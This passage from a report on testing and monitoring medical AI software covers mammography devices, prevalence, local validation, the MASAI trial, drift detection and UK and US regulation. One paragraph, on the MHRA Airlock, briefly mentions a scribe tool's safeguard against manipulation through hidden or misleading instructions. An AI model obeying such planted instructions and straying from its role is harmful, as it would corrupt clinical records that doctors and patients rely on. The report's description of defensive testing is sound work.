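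The FIDO Alliance's approach is the better model for a pass or fail decision. The company chooses the threshold, and the laboratory keeps it fixed while measuring both error rates. This is closer to clinical use than the comparisons in PI-CAI, where the organisers set the threshold to match the radiologists' results on the test cases. Medical certificates could also list the software version, the measured error rates and an expiry date.

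A clinical test can't rely on so few volunteers. A few hundred people can test for a false accept rate of one in 10,000 because each can be tested as an impostor against all the others, whereas each patient with cancer counts as only one case. Identity is also much easier to establish than a diagnosis, despite the mistakes NIST found. And a hospital has less reason to accept a 20% risk of passing an inadequate system, because a patient with a missed tumour has no backup equivalent to a PIN.

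Most requirements in this report concern errors that happen in 10% or 20% of ill patients, which a test set of ordinary size can measure. Some medical errors are much rarer, as fatal crashes are. To show with 95% confidence that a telephone service tells fewer than one in 100,000 callers with a heart attack to stay at home, an organiser would need to test it on about 300,000 such callers and find no mistakes. No hospital has a private test set that large, so evidence about errors this rare has to come from supervised use.

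## What happens after a system passes

Suppose a program finds 47 of the 50 cancers in the hospital's private test and passes. The hospital has good evidence that this version, at this cut-off, finds more than 80% of the cancers in women like those in the sample. The test gives no evidence about the next version, or about anything it didn't measure, such as how many women die of breast cancer. Even the tested version can do worse in practice, because other hospitals have different machines and patients, staff may ignore the program's advice or trust it too much, and conditions change over the years.

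### One program on three mammography machines

Screening programmes often use machines from several manufacturers. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites with machines made by Siemens, GE or Philips. The program had the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a medical device in Europe. It gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The researchers simulated screening in which women were recalled based on the score alone. The women had 130 cancers. Radiologists had found 115 of them at screening, and the other 15 were found within the following year.

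Among the cancers that radiologists had found, the median score was 75 on the Siemens machine and 74 on the GE machine, but only 28 on the Philips machine. A single cut-off therefore gave very different results on the three machines.

| Machine | Sensitivity and specificity at a common cut-off of 23 | Best cut-off for the machine | Sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% and 76.9% | 37 | 87.8% and 87.6% |
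| GE | 90.5% and 77.6% | 30 | 90.5% and 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7% and 95.4% | 16 | 77.1% and 92.0% |
| All three | 83.8% and 81.8% | | 85.4% and 87.7% |

If a hospital required a sensitivity above 75%, iCAD's program would pass, because its lower confidence bound on all the machines together was 76.4%. On the Philips machine alone, it found 23 of 35 cancers, and the lower bound was 47.8%. A hospital with only Philips machines could therefore buy the program after it passed and find that it missed a third of the cancers. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the program's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which probably explains the gap.

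Separate cut-offs reduced the share of mammograms that the program flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the program found two more cancers overall. But it still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. These results are probably a little too good, because the researchers used the same mammograms to choose the cut-offs and to test them. Blum and colleagues conclude that some hospitals may have to stop using AI on certain machines, and they warn that radiologists can misread the scores. On the Siemens machine, about a quarter of all mammograms score 21 or more, so a radiologist used to that machine may not be alarmed by a 28, which was a typical score for a cancer on the Philips machine.

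### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Even if a program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same at a new hospital, the proportion of its alarms that are correct depends on the proportion of patients who are ill. Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, compared a licensed program, mdprostate, with radiologists' routine readings at a Norwegian university hospital. They included only men who had a biopsy after the scan, and 830 of the 959 (86.5%) had significant cancer. At the usual cut-off, the program had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 37.2%.

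About 90% of the program's alarms were real, which sounds excellent. But a program that flagged every man would have reached 86.5%. If p is the share of patients who are ill,

share of alarms that are real = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

The table applies this formula to 1,000 men from the Norwegian hospital and from two groups with the cancer rates of PRIME and IP1-PROSTAGRAM, two of the trials in the PI-CAI-2B protocol.

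| Share of men with cancer | Men flagged | Of whom have cancer | Men cleared | Of whom have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.5% (Norwegian hospital) | 875 | 790 (90%) | 125 | 75 (60%) |
| 30% (men referred for diagnosis) | 714 | 274 (38%) | 286 | 26 (9%) |
| 4% (screening) | 639 | 37 (6%) | 361 | 3 or 4 (1%) |

An alarm from this program multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.913/0.628, or about 1.45, in every row, so most of the difference between 90% and 6% comes from how common cancer was among the patients. The odds of cancer after an all-clear vary just as much between rows. At the Norwegian hospital, a man the program cleared was still more likely than not to have cancer.

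The table changes only the prevalence, but moving to a different hospital would probably change sensitivity and specificity too. Doctors had suspected cancer in all the healthy men in the Norwegian study strongly enough to order a biopsy, so it was hard to rule out. Even the radiologists had a specificity of only 20.9% there, compared with 57.7% for the readers in the PI-CAI competition. The program's specificity might be much higher than 37.2% in a screening clinic, but the Norwegian data aren't enough to calculate it.

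Ferreira and colleagues call the program's performance comparable to the radiologists' because the AUROCs of 0.739 and 0.763 did not differ significantly. However, they set no non-inferiority margin, and the program missed 72 significant cancers while the radiologists missed 33. The program raised 81 false alarms and the radiologists raised 102. A hospital that mostly wants to avoid missed cancers should not treat the two as equal.

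### Testing on the hospital's own cases

A hospital can find such problems before patients depend on the program by running it on cases from its own archive. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Ontario. ("Challenge" here refers to difficult cases, not a competition.) The program flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read those first. Its developer reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%.

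The researchers first wrote down what the program was for and listed the kinds of case it might get wrong. They calculated how many images they needed, collected and labelled them, and ran the program. An expert then examined its errors one by one. Of the 410 images, 250 were a general sample of the hospitals' X-rays, and the rest were chosen to be difficult, such as blurred images and images showing urgent findings or rare conditions. For the general sample, the researchers wanted the lower confidence bounds on sensitivity and specificity to be above 85%. If the true values were both 95%, they needed at least 68 abnormal and 68 normal images to have an 80% chance of showing this.

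Sensitivity was about 21 points lower than the developer had reported (confidence interval 13.5 to 29.1 points), and specificity was about 10 points lower. That puts sensitivity at about 75%, and even the top of the interval, 82.5%, is below the 85% the researchers wanted. On urgent findings, the shortfall in sensitivity was about 43 points. The expert review also found dangerous individual errors, such as a missed pneumomediastinum (air leaked into the space between the lungs).

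The results on difficult cases show where a program fails but not how often it will, because the hospitals chose those images for their difficulty. Some groups also had only 20 images. Only the general sample can support a pass or fail decision.

Sanayei and colleagues estimate that a hospital group of this size needs about 400 images for such a test, or 1% of the 40,000 it takes in a year. Chest X-rays are an easy case, though, because about half of those at Trillium were abnormal. In breast screening, according to their sample size table, a hospital needs 94 cancers to show that a program with a true sensitivity of 90% has a sensitivity above 80%. At the cancer rate in the Kaiser data, finding 94 cancers takes about 8,500 examinations, so a small clinic might have to search several years of records or share the work with other clinics.

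Practice in the United States is uneven. The American College of Radiology (2026), the professional association of US radiologists, runs a recognition programme called ARCH-AI for practices that introduce AI safely, and a registry called Assess-AI that compares an AI program's results at each site with national benchmarks. The college has drafted a practice standard that it wants to develop into formal accreditation. But it told the FDA in February 2026 that hospitals receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, and that most practices, especially small ones, have to rely on manufacturers' assurances.

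### Radiologists working with the software

A local test of the software alone still doesn't show how well the hospital's radiologists will do with it. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well readers did with the PI-CAI system. Sixty-one readers from 17 countries each assessed 60 prostate scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the system's output and once without. The system marked suspicious areas and gave each patient a score from 1 to 10.

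The readers' average AUROC was 0.882 without the system and 0.916 with it. The system alone scored 0.947, so using it closed only about half of the gap between the readers and the system. The system's own score may be slightly too high, because the scans came from the hidden set that the PI-CAI organisers had also used to choose its component programs. With the system, the readers' sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

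A radiologist working with a program can find fewer cancers than the program would alone. In an invented example with 100 cancers, both find 75, the program alone finds 15, the radiologist alone finds five, and both miss five. The program's sensitivity is therefore 90% and the radiologist's is 80%. If the radiologist accepted all the program's correct alarms and kept all her own correct findings, together they would find 95. If she dismisses five of the program's 15 extra finds and drops two of her own five because the program didn't flag them, they find 88, which is more than she would find alone but fewer than the program would.

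Radiologists differ in how often they accept a correct alarm. The AUROC rose by 0.053 among the less experienced readers and by 0.018 among experts, so a specialist centre should expect a smaller benefit than the study's average. The study was also a laboratory test, in which a third of the men had cancer and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

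To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare outcomes for people whose doctors use the software with outcomes for similar people whose doctors don't. The Swedish trial MASAI did this with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026.

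Women were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

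The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round of screening, or within two years if there is no next round. These tumours tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper bound was below 1.20, so the AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but by a rough calculation two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the bound past that limit.

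The 12% fall in interval cancers with AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with a fall of 35% or a rise of 18%. Headlines like AusDoc's therefore go too far when they state that AI cut these cancers by 12%. The stronger finding is that the women were about as well protected while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, as reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

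The benefit of AI looked larger when measured by sensitivity, which was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both. Together with the interval cancers, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years.

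Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed, and the trial has not yet shown which. Either way, each one raises the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had had 338 cancers found at screening and the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the control group, even though no interval cancers had been prevented.

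A test of the software alone has the same weakness if its reference standard counts every tumour equally. Such a test also leaves out what happens after the software raises an alarm, such as whether a radiologist acts on it, whether the patient comes back for a biopsy, and whether earlier treatment works better. A program can therefore pass an accuracy test and still change little for patients.

Outcome trials are too slow to repeat for every software version. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main result almost five years later. A hospital that buys AI for screening now will probably get newer software than the trial tested. A reasonable compromise is to establish in a trial that a way of working is safe, and then use a smaller accuracy test to check that a new version isn't worse than the one in the trial.

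### Two tests for change over time

A program that works well at first can get worse when a hospital replaces a scanner or starts to serve different patients. One review found that only 9% of the AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, and hospitals' own checks are often manual and irregular. A 2025 proposal would replace these checks with two hypothesis tests, one for changes in the data and one for loss of performance.

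In the data test, the null hypothesis is that this month's patients and images resemble the earlier ones. In the performance test, it is that the program is as accurate as before. The performance test is slower because, unlike the data test, it requires the patients' true diagnoses.

The Swiss results show how large the difference in speed can be. If a clinic replaced its Siemens machine with the Philips one and left the cut-off at 23, the share of mammograms that the program flags would drop from 23.5% to 5.0%. After 100 women, the program would have flagged about five instead of 23 or 24. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

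The fall in sensitivity from 90.5% to 65.7% would take far longer to detect. The clinic could raise an alarm if the program missed at least four of 15 cancers. The program would miss that many about 5% of the time at its old sensitivity and about 81% of the time at the new one. But at the cancer rate in the Swiss study, the clinic would have to screen about 2,600 women to include 15 with cancer, and some missed cancers are found only a year or more after the scan.

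The data test can't replace the performance test, because data can change without hurting performance. If the clinic bought the GE machine instead, the median score would fall from 10 to 8. A data test with enough women would detect this, but the program's sensitivity at the common cut-off was 90.5% on both machines. Performance can also fall while the images stay the same, for example if doctors start counting a milder form of a disease as illness. A hospital can therefore use the data test as an early warning and investigate before switching the program off. After a large change like the one to the Philips machine, the hospital would be wise to suspend the program until it has checked some cases.

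Regular testing also creates false alarms, just as testing many entrants does. If a hospital tests every month, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and nothing changes, the hospital has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A stricter limit for each test would reduce false alarms but make real problems harder to detect, so the hospital has to weigh the risk of unnecessary investigations against the risk of late ones.

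### What the UK regulator learned from seven products

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has been studying these problems with manufacturers in a programme called the AI Airlock. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (June 2026) covers seven products examined between April 2025 and March 2026. Its main finding is that controlled tests don't reproduce real use well enough, so before manufacturers sell a product, they should plan how to monitor it.

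One of the seven was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Its developers tested a safeguard against attempts to manipulate the program with hidden or misleading instructions. In a virtual environment, the safeguard made the program much less likely to stray beyond its role. In real clinics it had no significant effect, because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate the program. A second safeguard, which removes invented content from the notes, worked well in both settings.

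The report also warns that users may check a program less carefully as it proves reliable. Suppose a program makes an error in 1% of notes. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, one note in 1,000 goes into the record with a mistake. If they become less careful and catch only half, five in 1,000 do, although the program hasn't changed. Tests of the data or of the program's accuracy would not detect this. Participants in the Airlock suggested measuring how long users spend on a review and how much they edit, as indirect signs of attention.

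The MHRA asks manufacturers to base their thresholds for action on what matters to patients, not only on what statistics can detect. The cancer detection tool Octopath had a sensitivity of about 91% that varied noticeably from week to week, which its developers attributed to changes in the patients. Hospitals should be careful with such explanations, because if 50 ill patients came through in a week, chance alone could move the measured sensitivity by about eight points in either direction.

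For updates, the report supports *predetermined change control plans*, in which the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, what evidence each will need and how it will reverse a change that goes wrong. The developers of an NHS tool that summarises patients' records when patients leave hospital apply this idea to monitoring. They track how often the tool invents or omits information, and they block any update that exceeds the limits for these errors. UK law did not provide for such plans during the programme. Draft regulations would now do so, except for the lowest-risk devices.

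The Airlock's evidence is thin because it comes from manufacturers' own case studies and from workshops, and its report doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough. But UK policy is moving in the same direction. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises MHRA, recommended continuous monitoring and staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's plates. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, but the government still has to put them into practice.

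### The US petition to skip premarket review

In the US, the debate has been over whether monitoring could replace some of the testing before sale. Most radiology software reaches the market through a *510(k)*, a submission showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise suspicious findings. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one earlier clearance for such software could have released further products without a new 510(k) if it monitored their performance and sold only to sites that trained their users.

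In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says the US may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, much less than in Europe or Asia. Rural patients may wait a long time for anyone to read their X-rays. The company argues that studies with many readers are expensive and unlike real practice, and that a good test of the software alone should usually be enough because doctors check its output anyway.

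The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that one clearance proves little about a company's next product, since detecting a lesion and judging whether it is cancer require different tests and expertise. It also said the petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. The FDA rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice a faulty program. In screening mammography, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

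The FDA and Harrison.ai draw different conclusions from the same statistic. Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission for one type of detection software on hold, always for reasons that included weak performance tests or results. The FDA takes this as evidence that even experienced companies need review, while Harrison.ai sees it as a sign that the agency asks for the wrong things. The statistic alone isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because a hold means only that the FDA wanted more information, not that the software would have harmed anyone.

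The American College of Radiology took a middle position. Its members worried that an exemption would shift the work of checking software onto hospitals that aren't paid for it. If the FDA granted one, the college wanted manufacturers to publish performance summaries and join an independent national registry. It also suggested that tests of the software alone might replace reader studies if use of the software were limited to doctors qualified to read the scans unaided.

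The prostate study by Twilt and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that last suggestion. All its readers were familiar with prostate MRI, yet the software still scored higher alone than they did when using it. A manufacturer that claims its software helps radiologists should therefore have to test radiologists using it. If it claims only that the software detects a certain share of cancers, a large test of the software alone is cheaper and more precise.

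Local checks are just as necessary after the FDA's refusal, since the program that did badly on the Swiss Philips machine already had its CE mark. At the common cut-off, it missed 12 cancers there, all of which radiologists had found. A hospital whose radiologists still read every scan and recorded each disagreement with the software would have seen about one such miss for every 480 women. If the hospital let the software clear scans on its own, it would learn of most misses only when the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.
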